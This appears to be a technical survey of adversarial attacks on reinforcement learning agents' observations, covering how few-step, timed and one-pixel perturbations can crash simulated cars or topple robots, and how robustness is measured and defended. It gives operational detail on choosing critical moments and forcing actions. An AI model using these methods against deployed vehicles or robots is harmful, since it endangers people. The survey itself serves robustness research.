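# Defending reinforcement learning policies against few-step adversarial attacks, and what attack efficiency implies for robustness

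## How attacks on an agent's observations work

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward over time. Researchers have used it to train agents that play video games and Go, control robots and steer cars. Most of these agents choose their actions with a neural network, and a carefully chosen change to a neural network's input can alter its output even when the change is too small for a person to notice.

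An observation attack tries to make an agent fail by changing what it observes, without changing its environment. For example, an attacker might add noise to a car's camera image or shift its GPS signal while the road stays the same. Some attacks need to alter only one to five observations in an episode of hundreds, so a designer would want to know whether protecting those few observations is enough.

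### A car on a 400-step lap

*Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses the car-racing simulator TORCS as one of its test beds, and TORCS serves as the running example here. At each time step t, the car is in a state s, which includes its position on the track, heading and speed. The agent receives an observation of that state through sensor readings such as speed and distance from the centre of the road. It then picks an action a, which in one version of the experiment was one of seven steering positions. The simulator moves the car and gives the agent a reward, which was highest when the car drove fast, pointed along the road and stayed near the middle. A complete run is called an episode, and in this case it was a lap of 400 steps.

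The return is the total reward of an episode. Many algorithms discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯. The policy π is the rule that turns an observation into an action. The clean return is the policy's return without an attack, and the worst-case return is its return against the most damaging attacker allowed.

Much of this field also relies on the action value Q(s,a), which is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. The seven steering positions have similar action values on a straight road, where the car has room to correct a mistake, but their values can differ widely in a corner. A critical state is one where a single wrong action loses much of the remaining return. On the lap that Sun and colleagues plotted, their attack tended to target steps 105 to 135, around a corner.

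### Why a small change can flip the output

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known explanation of why small input changes can have a large effect. The explanation uses a simple model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who may change each input by at most ε can increase the sum most by raising every input with a positive weight by ε and lowering every input with a negative weight by ε. The sum then rises by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average absolute value of the weights. The total shift therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though the limit on each change stays fixed.

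A typical Atari-playing network takes four images of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 inputs, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If we assume for illustration that every weight has size 0.1, an attack with ε = 0.001 shifts the sum by about 2.8. Random noise of the same size would typically shift it by about 0.017, because most of the noise cancels out.

Real networks are not linear, so the attacker computes the gradient, which measures how the network's error J responds to a small change in each input. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) then moves every input by ε in the direction that increases the error, adding η = ε·sign(∇J). The method takes little computation and it works, though perhaps not for the reason its inventors gave. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that an image and its altered copy lie in one region where the network behaves linearly. It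 found that they did not, and that the network was more non-linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions.

Agents have a second weakness that even a flawless network would not fix. The right action in one state may be wrong in a neighboring state, so an attacker who makes one state look like the other can cause a correct policy to choose the wrong action. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives a three-state example. The policy that was optimal without an attacker earned nothing once the attacker misreported the states, while a random policy still earned some reward.

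### From a wrong answer to a bad outcome

An attack on an image classifier succeeds as soon as the label is wrong. An agent makes hundreds of decisions, and many wrong ones have almost no effect on the outcome, so the attacker tries to cause errors that lead to a serious failure, such as a crash.

At each attacked step, the car is in state s, but the attacker replaces the agent's true observation with an altered one, s̃. The agent takes the action π(s̃), and the simulator moves the car on from its true state, s. Because the attacker changes neither the rewards nor the physics, *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) concludes that any loss must come from a poor choice of action. An alteration that doesn't change the agent's action therefore does no harm.

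The effects of a wrong action, however, can outlast the attack. Sun and colleagues assessed damage three steps after the altered observation, because a bad steering command usually takes a couple of steps to have a visible effect. By then, the car's observations may be accurate again, but it may already be heading for the barrier.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) defines the optimal attacker as the one that minimizes the policy's expected return. Against a fixed policy, finding that attacker is a reinforcement learning problem in which the attacker's action is the altered observation and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. The attacker can therefore be trained with the same algorithms as the agent.

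Zhang and colleagues proved that an attack on every step reduces value by at most α times the largest shift in action probabilities that the attacker can cause in any state, where α is 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²] times the largest possible reward. With γ = 0.99, α is 19,802 times that reward. Two returns can differ by at most 200 times the largest reward, so the bound is informative only when the attacker can shift less than about 1% of the probability.

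An agent's vulnerability depends on its task as well as its network. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two routes home that earn the same clean return, but one passes right beside a bomb. An agent on that route is in danger even if its network barely reacts to altered inputs, because a very small deviation is enough to reach the bomb.

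### Two limits on the attacker

Researchers limit what the attacker can do, because an attacker who could show the agent anything at any time would make the problem trivial. The attack radius ε caps the change to a single observation, usually measured as the largest change to any one of its numbers. The step budget N caps how many observations the attacker may alter in an episode. An every-step attack on the 400-step lap has N = 400, and a few-step attack might have N = 1.

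Researchers can limit the size of each perturbation (ε) without limiting the number of attacked steps (N), or the reverse. Many papers on defences fix ε and let the attacker act at every step. Sun and colleagues' formal problem statement caps N but sets no fixed ε. Values of ε are hard to compare between studies because the same number is a different size of change in metres than in rescaled sensor values. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) applies the limit to raw readings, so it treats each budget as specific to its environment.

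In theory, an every-step attacker is at least as strong as a few-step attacker with the same radius, because it can leave most observations unchanged. A policy that withstands the worst every-step attack would therefore withstand the few-step one too. But experiments rarely find the worst attack. They run particular algorithms, some of which choose a wrong action for the agent at each step without accounting for where it leads. A good score against those algorithms may be weak evidence that a policy can withstand one well-timed alteration, and weaker still if that alteration has a larger radius.

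### Which actions can an attacker force?

Given a radius, the attacker can make the policy choose only certain actions in a given state. These are the forceable actions:

A_adv(s) = {a : π(s̃) = a for some s̃ within ε of s}

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a car's policy reads only x, the car's distance to the right of the centre line. The policy steers left when x is above 0.1, right when x is below −0.1, and straight ahead otherwise. The true value of x is 0.15, so the policy steers left if it observes x correctly. In a left-hand corner, the action values are 50 for left, 42 for straight and 5 for right. At the same x on a straight stretch of road, they are 50, 49 and 46.

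| Attack radius ε | Values of x the attacker can show | Forceable actions | Largest loss in the corner | Largest loss on the straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.12 to 0.18 | left | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.25 | left, straight | 8 | 1 |
| 0.30 | −0.15 to 0.45 | left, straight, right | 45 | 4 |

An attack does damage only if a harmful action exists and the attacker can make the agent choose it. In the corner, "right" is always a disaster, but an attacker with a radius of 0.10 cannot make the agent choose it. On the straight, an attacker with a radius of 0.30 can force any action, but none of them does much damage.

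These losses assume a single alteration, after which the agent goes back to accurate observations. For an attacker who may strike at every step, Liang and colleagues define a worst-case action value that looks ahead to the later attacks as well:

Q_worst(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ · E[min Q_worst(s′,a′)]

Here R is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, E averages over the possible next states, and the minimum is over the forceable actions a′ in s′. Testing every altered observation on a large network is infeasible, so Liang and colleagues compute upper and lower bounds on its output, layer by layer. The set of actions these bounds allow contains every forceable action and possibly some others, so the estimate errs on the pessimistic side.

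### The first experiments attacked every frame

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) were the first to use such alterations against trained agents, in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. They trained policies for four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) with three algorithms: DQN, which learns action values, and TRPO and A3C, which train a policy network directly. They applied FGSM to every frame, pushing the policy away from the action it rated highest.

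In many cases, a radius of 0.001 cut the return by half or more. That is about a quarter of one grey level in an 8-bit image, so storing the altered frame in that format rounds it back to the original. The attacker must therefore be able to change the numbers just before they enter the network. An attacker working through an 8-bit camera feed would need a larger change.

The attacks did even more damage when the same total change was concentrated in a few pixels. In Pong, the most effective change of this kind drew a fake ball below the real one. Policies trained with DQN were generally the most fragile, though the comparison used at most three policies for each game and algorithm. The attack did not choose when to strike or take the final score into account, and later researchers worked on both limitations.

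### What the attacker knows

Huang and colleagues also varied the attacker's knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the policy network and can compute gradients on it. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no inside knowledge, so Huang and colleagues computed the alterations on a substitute policy trained for the same game. The attacks grew weaker as the attacker knew less, but in most games, alterations computed on a policy trained with a different algorithm still lowered the return significantly. The 2026 attack on robot controllers requires even less knowledge. It uses only recordings of the task performed safely, which need not come from the controller under attack.

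An attacker who knows every weight of a policy might still not know about the detector that screens its inputs, whereas an adaptive attacker knows about both. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence has been fully specified, restricted only by the agreed limits.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defeated all thirteen published defences it examined, although nearly all the designers had already run attacks they considered adaptive. No single method of attack worked on every defence, so each needed its own. Those defences protected classifiers, so the result applies to agents only by analogy. However, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the same pattern of defences that pass weak tests and fail against stronger attackers. A designer can test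 a defended agent by freezing it and training an attacker against it. Venkatesh and colleagues did this, and gave some of their attackers access to the agent's running list of possible true states.

### Where a defence can act

A designer can intervene while the agent trains, when an observation arrives, or when the agent chooses its action.

Defences applied during training change the policy. The designer may train it on altered observations, or penalise it when alterations within the attack radius change its action. Either way, the finished policy runs as fast as an ordinary one. Surveys sort defences in slightly different ways. For example, *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another's outputs, alongside training and detection.

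Defences at the input try to recognise an altered observation and discard or repair it. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* that discarding only suits tasks where the agent can skip an observation without acting. It would not suit a car in the middle of a turn, which has to keep steering.

Defences applied when the agent chooses an action allow for the possibility that its observation is false. The agent considers every possible true state within ε of its observation, finds the lowest value each action could have across those states, and takes the action whose lowest value is highest. This requires extra computation at every step and can make the agent too cautious when there is no attacker.

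Zhang and colleagues proved that in some tasks, no policy that relies only on the current observation achieves the highest possible value in every state against the strongest attacker. The designer may therefore have to accept a lower return in one state to protect another.

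## Attacks that need only one to five steps

Huang and colleagues altered every frame that reached the agent. Other researchers then tried to do the same damage with fewer alterations, partly because an attacker who rarely interferes is harder to detect. In 2017, one attack needed about a quarter of the steps in an Atari game. In 2020, Sun and colleagues crashed a simulated car by altering one observation on a 400-step lap.

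Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, used the agent's value function, its estimate of future reward, to choose which frames to alter. This did more damage than altering frames at a similar frequency without guidance. They also tried altering frames at fixed intervals, which still took about 120 altered frames per episode by Sun and colleagues' count.

### Striking when the agent is confident

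Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed the strategically-timed attack. Their example was Pong. While the ball is far from the paddle, a wrong move costs the agent nothing, but when the ball is about to arrive, the same move can lose the point. The attacker needs a signal that tells these moments apart, and Lin and colleagues took it from the agent's own confidence:

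c(s) = max π(a|s) − min π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability the policy gives action a in state s, so c is the gap between the highest and lowest action probabilities. It is near 0 when the agent is indifferent between actions and near 1 when it strongly prefers one. For DQN, Lin and colleagues converted the action values to probabilities with a softmax, which gives higher-valued actions larger probabilities.

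The attacker acts whenever c reaches a threshold β, and tries to make the agent take the action it rates lowest. Lin and colleagues computed the alteration with the Carlini–Wagner method, which searches for a small change that produces a chosen wrong output. They stopped the search once the largest change to any pixel fell below 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two grey levels in an 8-bit image.

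In tests on five Atari games, they needed to attack an average of 25% of the steps to cut the agents' return as much as attacking every step did. According to Schott and colleagues, the timing rule requires only one pass through the policy network. But β controls the number of attacked steps only indirectly, so the attacker cannot fix that number in advance. The rule also ignores everything that happens after the current step.

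The same paper describes an "enchanting" attack that uses a video prediction model to plan a route to a state the attacker has chosen, then alters one observation after another to steer the agent there. It reached targets up to 40 steps away more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It worked less well in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where randomly appearing enemies made the future harder to predict.

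### The critical point attack

Sun and colleagues' critical point attack uses forecasting to choose the moment. The attacker first trains a prediction model, a network that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. Sun and colleagues trained theirs on about 20 million frames recorded during the victim's own training. The attacker also needs the victim's policy, to work out how the agent will react once the alterations stop. At each step, the attack then proceeds as follows:

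1. Predict the state M steps ahead if nobody interferes.
2. Predict the state M steps ahead if the attacker forces a particular series of N actions and the agent then carries on normally.
3. Score both predicted states with a danger function T and take the difference, |T(s′) − T(s)|.
4. Repeat this for the other possible series of actions. If the difference exceeds a threshold Δ, force those actions. If no series passes, wait one step and start again.

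For the car, N was 1, M was 3, and T was the distance from the centre of the road. The attacker considered 200 steering angles at every step, which took about 600 predictions. In one example, no angle passed the threshold at step 36. At step 64, one angle would have put the car in danger by step 67, so the attacker acted then. A single alteration of this kind usually made the car crash or lose control.

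The attack needed two consecutive alterations in Pong and Breakout, because one wrong move did not stop the paddle from catching the ball. For these games, the danger function multiplied the distance between paddle and ball by the probability that the ball would get past the paddle. Those positions cannot be read directly from screen images, so Sun and colleagues had the model predict the contents of the game's memory instead.

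The attacker has to tune the threshold Δ. If it is too low, the attacker uses up its few steps when they do little harm, and if it is too high, a suitable moment may never come. For the car, about 0.82 worked best. Useful values ranged from 9 to 56 in Pong but only from 23 to 43 in Breakout.

### Why the older attack struck on the straight

In their introduction, Sun and colleagues contrast the one or two steps their attack needs with the 25% of steps that Lin and colleagues needed, and incorrectly say that both figures refer to the same applications. Lin and colleagues' 25% is an average over five Atari games, which included neither Breakout nor TORCS. It is the share of steps they had to attack to match the effect of attacking every step.

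Sun and colleagues' experiments give a fairer comparison. The strategically-timed attack needed 6 steps in Pong and 5 in Breakout to match the critical point attack, which needed 2 in each game. The gap was far wider in TORCS, where the strategically-timed attack needed about 80 steps, or 20% of the lap, to do what the critical point attack did in one. Because the strategically-timed attack works only when the agent chooses from a list of actions, Sun and colleagues trained a separate TORCS driver with A3C and seven steering positions, and ran both attacks on it.

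On the lap that Sun and colleagues plotted, the older attack tended to strike on a straight, between steps 65 and 95, while the critical point attack tended to strike in the corner that followed. They attribute the older attack's timing to the higher reward the car earns on the straight, which makes the agent strongly prefer one action there even though a mistake would do little harm.

Confidence can mislead the attacker. Suppose three steering actions have values of 50, 45 and 45 on a straight, and 50, 42 and 5 in a corner. With the softmax that Lin and colleagues used for DQN, these invented values give c = 0.98 on the straight and c = 1.00 in the corner. The two scores are almost the same, even though taking the worst action instead of the best loses nine times as much value in the corner.

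In Pong and Breakout, confidence and danger rise together as the ball nears the paddle, and Sun and colleagues found that the two attacks picked out similar moments. That probably explains why the older attack came much closer to matching the newer one in those games. On this lap, however, a defender who used the agent's confidence to decide which moments to protect would have protected the straight but not the corner.

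### The antagonist attack

The attacker has to write the danger function by hand, and what to include is not always obvious. Sun and colleagues first tried the agent's reward function as a general-purpose substitute, but reward predictions became inaccurate over longer horizons. Their antagonist attack avoids the need for a handwritten function by training a second agent to carry out the attack.

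At each step, the antagonist receives the current state and outputs a number p and a target action. If p is above 0.5 and some of the step budget remains, the attacker alters the observation to make the victim take the target action. Otherwise the victim acts normally. The antagonist's reward is the negative of the victim's, so over many episodes it learns when to attack and which action to force. Sun and colleagues trained separate antagonists for budgets of one to five steps.

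They tested the antagonist on the two Atari games and four tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In InvertedPendulum the agent balances a pole on a cart, and in the other three it makes a simulated robot hop, walk or run. They trained these victims with PPO, an algorithm that adjusts a policy network directly. The table shows how many steps each attack had to alter to cut the return significantly.

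| Task | Strategically-timed attack | Critical point attack | Antagonist attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORCS | about 80 | 1 | not reported |
| Pong | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Breakout | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Hopper | cannot run | not reported | 1 |
| InvertedPendulum | cannot run | not reported | 2 |
| Walker2d | cannot run | not reported | 3 |
| HalfCheetah | cannot run | not reported | 5 |

In Atari, the antagonist needed one more step than the critical point attack, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the antagonist's lack of knowledge about the game. They do not explain the differences among the robots. One likely reason is that in the standard versions of Hopper and Walker2d, a fall ends the episode and all further reward, whereas HalfCheetah has no such rule, so the robot can recover.

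Each MuJoCo step lasts about 4 milliseconds, so five altered observations cover about 20 milliseconds in total. But the antagonist may spread them across the episode, so a defender cannot assume they will be consecutive.

### Limits of the 2020 experiments

The Atari counts appear to cover a single life or ball, not a whole game. Sun and colleagues say that the antagonist needed three steps "in one life cycle". The older attack's figures fit this reading. Its 6 steps in Pong were 9.0% of the total and its 5 steps in Breakout were 4.5%, which implies totals of only about 67 and 111 steps. An attacker trying to ruin a full game of Breakout, which has five lives, might have to attack several times.

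A bigger gap is that Sun and colleagues did not limit the size of the alterations to a fixed attack radius. They used the Carlini–Wagner method to produce whatever action the attacker had chosen, and assumed a 100% success rate. An attacker limited to a strict radius might be unable to force the most damaging action at the critical moment.

The paper also describes this step only for policies that pick the most probable action from a list. Its main TORCS driver, trained with the DDPG algorithm, outputs a steering angle instead. The paper does not explain how the attacker forces a particular angle, or how much the sensor readings would have to change.

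Sun and colleagues also forced the same steering actions in the simulator and found that the critical point attack had predicted the critical moments with 81.5% accuracy, so an attacker who relies on one strike will sometimes waste it.

For a designer, the most important limit is that none of the victim agents had a defence. Sun and colleagues did not retrain an agent on their attacks or put a detector in front of one, and they left robustness to future work. Their results show that ordinary agents can fail after very few alterations, but not which defence would help.

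### One pixel in six frames

An attacker can also limit how much of each image they change. In *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) changed only a few pixels in selected frames. Their attacker could submit images to the policy and see its action probabilities, but could not see its weights or compute gradients.

The attacker used a genetic algorithm to find an alteration. It starts with ten candidates, each specifying which pixels to change and their new values. It keeps the highest-scoring candidates, then recombines and mutates them to make new ones. The score is the probability of the most likely alternative action minus the probability of the original action. Once the score is positive, the agent's choice has changed and the search can stop. The attacker could make at most 400 evaluations per frame.

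Qu and colleagues' timing rule uses the normalised entropy of the action probabilities, which is near 0 when one action has almost all the probability and 1 when all actions are equally likely. The attacker acts when the entropy falls below a threshold. Like Lin and colleagues' rule, this measures the policy's confidence rather than the damage an attack would do, so it may have the same weakness on a racetrack, but Qu and colleagues tested only Atari games.

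One study tested attacks on policies trained with four algorithms on six games. In Breakout, changing one pixel in each selected frame cut the return by more than half for all four policies. The DQN policy did worst, with its return falling from 224 to 13.7 when one pixel was changed in each of about six frames, out of an average of 535. A policy trained with PPO2, a version of PPO, also lost much of its return, but the attack had to change 27 frames. In most games, changing four pixels per frame was enough to defeat the policies almost completely.

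These attacks are small only in the number of pixels they change. Qu and colleagues let a chosen pixel take any value from black to white, so the attack radius could be as large as the image format permits. A defence designed for faint changes across the whole image therefore does not guarantee protection against a large change to one pixel.

Qu and colleagues also found that the alteration from the previously attacked frame was a good starting point for the next search, and sometimes worked unchanged. An attacker may therefore be able to act in real time even without the policy's weights.

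### Tests with bounded alterations

In *Less is More*, Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024) addressed part of what Sun and colleagues had left open. They trained an antagonist against simulated cars turning left across traffic at a junction without lights. They capped the size of each perturbation and told the antagonist how many attacks it had left and which action the victim was about to take. They rewarded it for causing collisions, because an antagonist trained to lower the victim's reward might have learned only to slow the car down.

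The cars collided in 88% to 98% of test runs with an average of 2 to 3.5 strikes per episode, compared with 0% to 20% without attacks. One of the four victims used FNI-RL, an algorithm designed for safe driving, but its collision rate still rose from 2% to between 89% and 94%. However, an episode lasted at most 30 steps, so three strikes make up at least a tenth of it, a much larger share than one step in 400.

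Fan and colleagues also tested the assumption that the attacker can always force the chosen action. When they replaced the car's action directly, the collision rate rose to between 94% and 100%. The small difference suggests that this attacker had little trouble forcing the action. Real alterations did sometimes fail, but the antagonist could then strike again, which is one reason a higher cap on strikes led to more collisions. The collision rate also depended on traffic, falling to between 64% and 84% when fewer cars were on the road.

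They describe the attacker as having no knowledge of the policy's gradients, yet they computed the alterations with FGSM and with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats smaller FGSM-like steps. Both methods need gradients, either from the policy itself or a substitute.

Attacking fewer steps did not always make the attack weaker. Against one driver trained with the SAC algorithm, an antagonist that used PGD at every step caused collisions in 79% of runs, while the one with a limited budget caused them in 98%. *Strategically-timed State-Observation Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* also reports a timed attack on continuous control tasks that outperformed an attack on every step. Neither every-step attack can have been the strongest possible, because an attacker free to act at every step could make the same changes as the more selective attack and leave the other steps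 alone.

An attack that alters few frames can also be weak. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested attacks at fixed intervals on Dreamer agents, which learn an internal model of their environment and plan with it. They scored performance on a scale where 1 is the maximum, averaged over several attack radii. Under an attack that disrupts the internal model, the standard Dreamer agent scored 0.585 when every frame was altered, 0.803 when every second frame was altered, and 0.963 when every sixth frame was altered. The last score was almost the same as with random noise. These agents carry a memory from frame to frame, and clean frames seem to help them recover, so the result may not transfer to simpler policies. Still, the attack on every sixth frame made far more alterations than Sun and colleagues' antagonist did, but had little effect.

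Good timing can be hard to learn. In *Sharpening the Spear*, Fan, Lei and Chang (2025) used an attack radius of 0.05 and allowed at most four strikes per episode in two driving tasks, turning left and merging onto a main road. An antagonist that learns from scratch rarely finds a successful attack with so few attempts. They therefore trained a network to imitate successful attacks from earlier antagonists, then encouraged the new antagonist to stay close to that network's behavior until its own results improved.

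With this help, the antagonist caused average collision rates of 56% to 83% across six combinations of driver and task. The help did not always increase collisions. In the merging task with a driver trained using TD3, the collision rate was 66% without the help and 56% with it.

The risk of testing a defence with a weak attacker is clearest in the left-turn task with a TD3 driver. Five antagonists trained from scratch averaged a 39% collision rate, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. Five that had learned from earlier attacks averaged 81%, with a standard deviation of less than one point. The driver, attack radius and step budget were the same in both cases, so a designer who had trained only one antagonist from scratch could easily have concluded that the car was robust when the attacker was poor.

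## What a minimum number of attacked steps measures, and what it requires

In the attack experiments, it took one altered observation to make the racing car agent fail, two for the Pong agent and five for the HalfCheetah agent. In *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) turned this kind of count into a benchmark for comparing policies.

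The definitions of resilience and robustness used here both depend on loss, which is the return an agent earns undisturbed minus the return it earns under attack. Resilience is the smallest number of alterations that causes the largest possible loss. Robustness is the largest loss an attacker can cause with a fixed number of alterations, so a higher figure means a less robust policy.

To measure both, Behzadan and Hsu train an attacker with DQN. At each step the attacker sees the state and the action the agent is about to take. It then either does nothing or makes the agent take the action with the lowest action value. The attacker loses one point for each action it changes, and at the end of the episode it receives the maximum score minus the agent's score.

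They tested three policies on CartPole, a task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent earns one point per step, up to 500. The episode ends early if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves too far from the centre.

| Policy | Alterations used to cause the largest loss | Points lost | Points lost with five alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 6.95 | 491.15 | 462.5 |
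| PPO2 | 7.72 | 490.47 | 268.2 |
| A2C | 8.71 | 488.16 | 224 |

The minimum counts in the first column make the three policies almost equally fragile, since they differ by less than two alterations. After five alterations, however, the DQN policy keeps fewer than 40 of its 500 points, while the A2C policy keeps 276. The minimum count only marks where the damage stops growing, so two policies with similar counts can lose very different amounts before that point. The last column is more useful to a designer who expects an attacker to manage five alterations.

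However, that column is rougher than the others. The published procedure penalizes the attacker five points for each alteration beyond the cap, which is little when a few more could gain it over 200 points. Behzadan and Hsu appear to have read the losses off the training curves, at points where the attacker was using about five alterations. A better-trained attacker might do more damage to PPO2 and A2C with the same five. The ranking also covers three particular policies, so it is weak evidence about the algorithms that produced them.

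### Seven alterations in nine steps

An attack that alters seven steps of a 500-step task can be close to an every-step attack. If an agent that normally scores 500 loses 491 points, its episode lasted only about nine steps, and the attacker altered roughly seven of them. Sun and colleagues' single alteration on a 400-step lap is a different kind of result, because the car had driven normally before it.

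Behzadan and Hsu also found that most alterations came at the start of the episode, which they take as evidence against the idea that the best moments to attack lie near the end. A simpler explanation is that every step is worth one point, so the agent loses far more points if the pole falls at step 9 than at step 400. The attacker would have a reason to attack early even if the agent were equally vulnerable at every step.

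The count also depends on the definition of failure. Behzadan and Hsu looked for the largest possible loss, whereas Sun and colleagues looked for a significant one, so the two alterations that sufficed for the InvertedPendulum robot are not comparable with the seven for CartPole. Some failures do not show up in the return. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) attacked teams of agents trained to respect safety limits. Their attack caused more safety violations than earlier attacks but left the task reward roughly intact, so it would appear nearly harmless on a benchmark that measures only lost return.

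### A successful attack gives only an upper limit

Let the true minimum, k*, be the fewest alterations with which an allowed attack can make the agent fail. An attack that succeeds with k alterations proves that k* is at most k, but not that k − 1 alterations are safe, because the attacker may have missed a better plan.

To prove that one alteration is safe, a designer would have to rule out every one-step attack. On the TORCS lap, Sun and colleagues considered 200 steering angles at each step, so there are 80,000 one-step attacks over 400 steps. A simulator could try them all. With two alterations, there are about 3.2 billion combinations. Even a complete search would cover only one starting position and those 200 angles.

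Published counts have fallen as attackers improved. In TORCS, the count against the same driver dropped from about 80 attacked steps to 1. *STA* (Xiong and Chang, 2026) reports a recent improvement, an attacker that learns when to strike and whether to target the camera or the car's numerical readings. It replaces the chosen input with one from a few steps earlier, so the policy receives genuine but outdated information. Against a PPO driver in the CARLA driving simulator, this attack caused collisions at more than twice the rate of the strongest rival attack, with 17.8% fewer attempts.

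Behzadan and Hsu describe their counts as a loose lower bound on resilience because they let the attacker force any action. A real attacker with a limited radius might need more alterations. But their attacker may not have found the best plan, and a better one might need fewer, so 6.95 is not a strict bound on the number of alterations a real attacker would need.

### Why an every-step guarantee covers few-step attacks

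Let W_N be a policy's worst-case return when the attacker may alter at most N observations, each within the same radius ε. For an episode of T steps:

clean return = W₀ ≥ W₁ ≥ W₂ ≥ ⋯ ≥ W_T

The order holds because an attacker can leave spare alterations unused. If a designer proves that W_T is at least 300, the agent will therefore also earn at least 300 against any attacker limited to one or five steps. The proof doesn't carry over to a larger radius, so a guarantee for every step at ε = 0.05 doesn't cover even one alteration at ε = 0.30.

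A policy that survives any single alteration may still collapse under two. But a designer who is only worried about a few alterations may not want to sacrifice performance to protect against hundreds. Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, studied this trade-off for environments that can depart from their expected behaviour at most D times. They simulated a shop that orders stock over 100 days and occasionally faces a rush of customers. A plan that ignored rushes and one that prepared for a rush every day both did badly. A plan that allowed for about the expected number of rushes did nearly as well as the best policy that accounted for them.

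Mannor and colleagues find such plans by working backwards from the last step and computing a value for each combination of state and remaining deviations. The same method can evaluate a fixed policy under a few-step observation attack:

W_n(s) = min{ Q_n(s, π(s)), min Q_{n−1}(s, a) }

The inner minimum is over the actions a that the attacker can force. Q_n(s,a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state when n alterations remain. At each state, the attacker either waits and keeps all n alterations or uses one to force an action. With n = 0, the formula gives the clean value. When n is at least the number of steps left, it gives Zhang and colleagues' worst case, in which every step can be attacked. Finding the best policy is harder than evaluating one. Mannor and colleagues' planner observes after each step whether a deviation occurred, while an agent under attack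 usually isn't shown which observations were false.

For large networks, designers usually have test scores instead of a proof. Any attack's result is only an upper limit on the worst-case return, just as the number of steps altered in a successful attack is only an upper limit on k*. The Hopper experiments in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* show how loose that limit can be. One agent, trained to keep its actions stable under small alterations, had a return of 3,705 without an attack. Its return was 3,789 under an attack that used value estimates to choose its alterations, and 1,076 under an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. Both attackers could alter every observation within a radius of 0.075.

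Even 1,076 may be too optimistic, because *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) introduced an attack that did more damage than this kind of learned attacker in most of its robot-control tests. However, the new attack needs access to the victim's network.

### Two causes behind one number

The minimum number of steps an attacker must alter depends on how little the task tolerates wrong actions and on how easily the attacker can change the network's choice of action. Behzadan and Hsu assume that the attacker can always force any action, which removes the second factor, so their benchmark measures how well a policy survives wrong actions. Sun and colleagues' counts rest on a similar assumption and mostly measure the same thing.

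Making a network much harder to fool would not change its benchmark score if the network still acted the same way on accurate observations. The DQN policy's large loss with five alterations therefore shows only that the policy rarely recovers from the positions that five wrong pushes leave the pole in. It is not evidence that the network is easy to fool.

A designer can separate the causes by running each attack twice, first replacing the agent's action directly and then altering its observation within the radius. Fan and colleagues made this comparison for simulated cars and found only a small difference, so in their case the networks provided little protection. A large difference would suggest that the network provided much of the protection.

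In one experiment from *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, the agent looked up its actions in a table instead of using a neural network. An attacker who could misreport the agent's position on a small grid by one cell still made it walk into a trap repeatedly. A policy that also remembered past observations and actions earned close to the full reward under the same attack, using only eight memory states. However, the attacker stayed fixed while the solver looked for that policy, so the result doesn't show how well the policy would do against an attacker trained to beat it.

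### When one alteration is enough

For a policy that reacts only to its current observation and always responds to it in the same way, a standard identity in reinforcement learning splits the damage into separate steps:

expected loss = E[ sum over attacked steps t of γᵗ · (V(s_t) − Q(s_t, a_t)) ]

V(s_t) is the return the agent would earn from state s_t if the attacks stopped, and a_t is the action the attacker forces. Unattacked steps add nothing to the sum because the agent takes its usual action there.

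If the attacker alters only one observation, the sum has a single term. An action is fatal if taking it once makes the agent fail, even when all its later observations are accurate. One alteration is enough exactly when the agent can reach, without earlier interference, a state in which the attacker can force a fatal action. If the environment is random, the agent must also reach that state often enough to matter.

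If k alterations cause a total loss of L, at least one of them must account for L/k or more. The A2C policy lost 224 points to five alterations, so at least one wrong push accounted for about 45 points or more. But the agent might have reached the state where that happened only because of an earlier attack. One wrong push may do little immediate harm to a well-balanced pole but tilt it enough for the next push to cause a large loss. A designer who inspects only normal episodes would miss such states.

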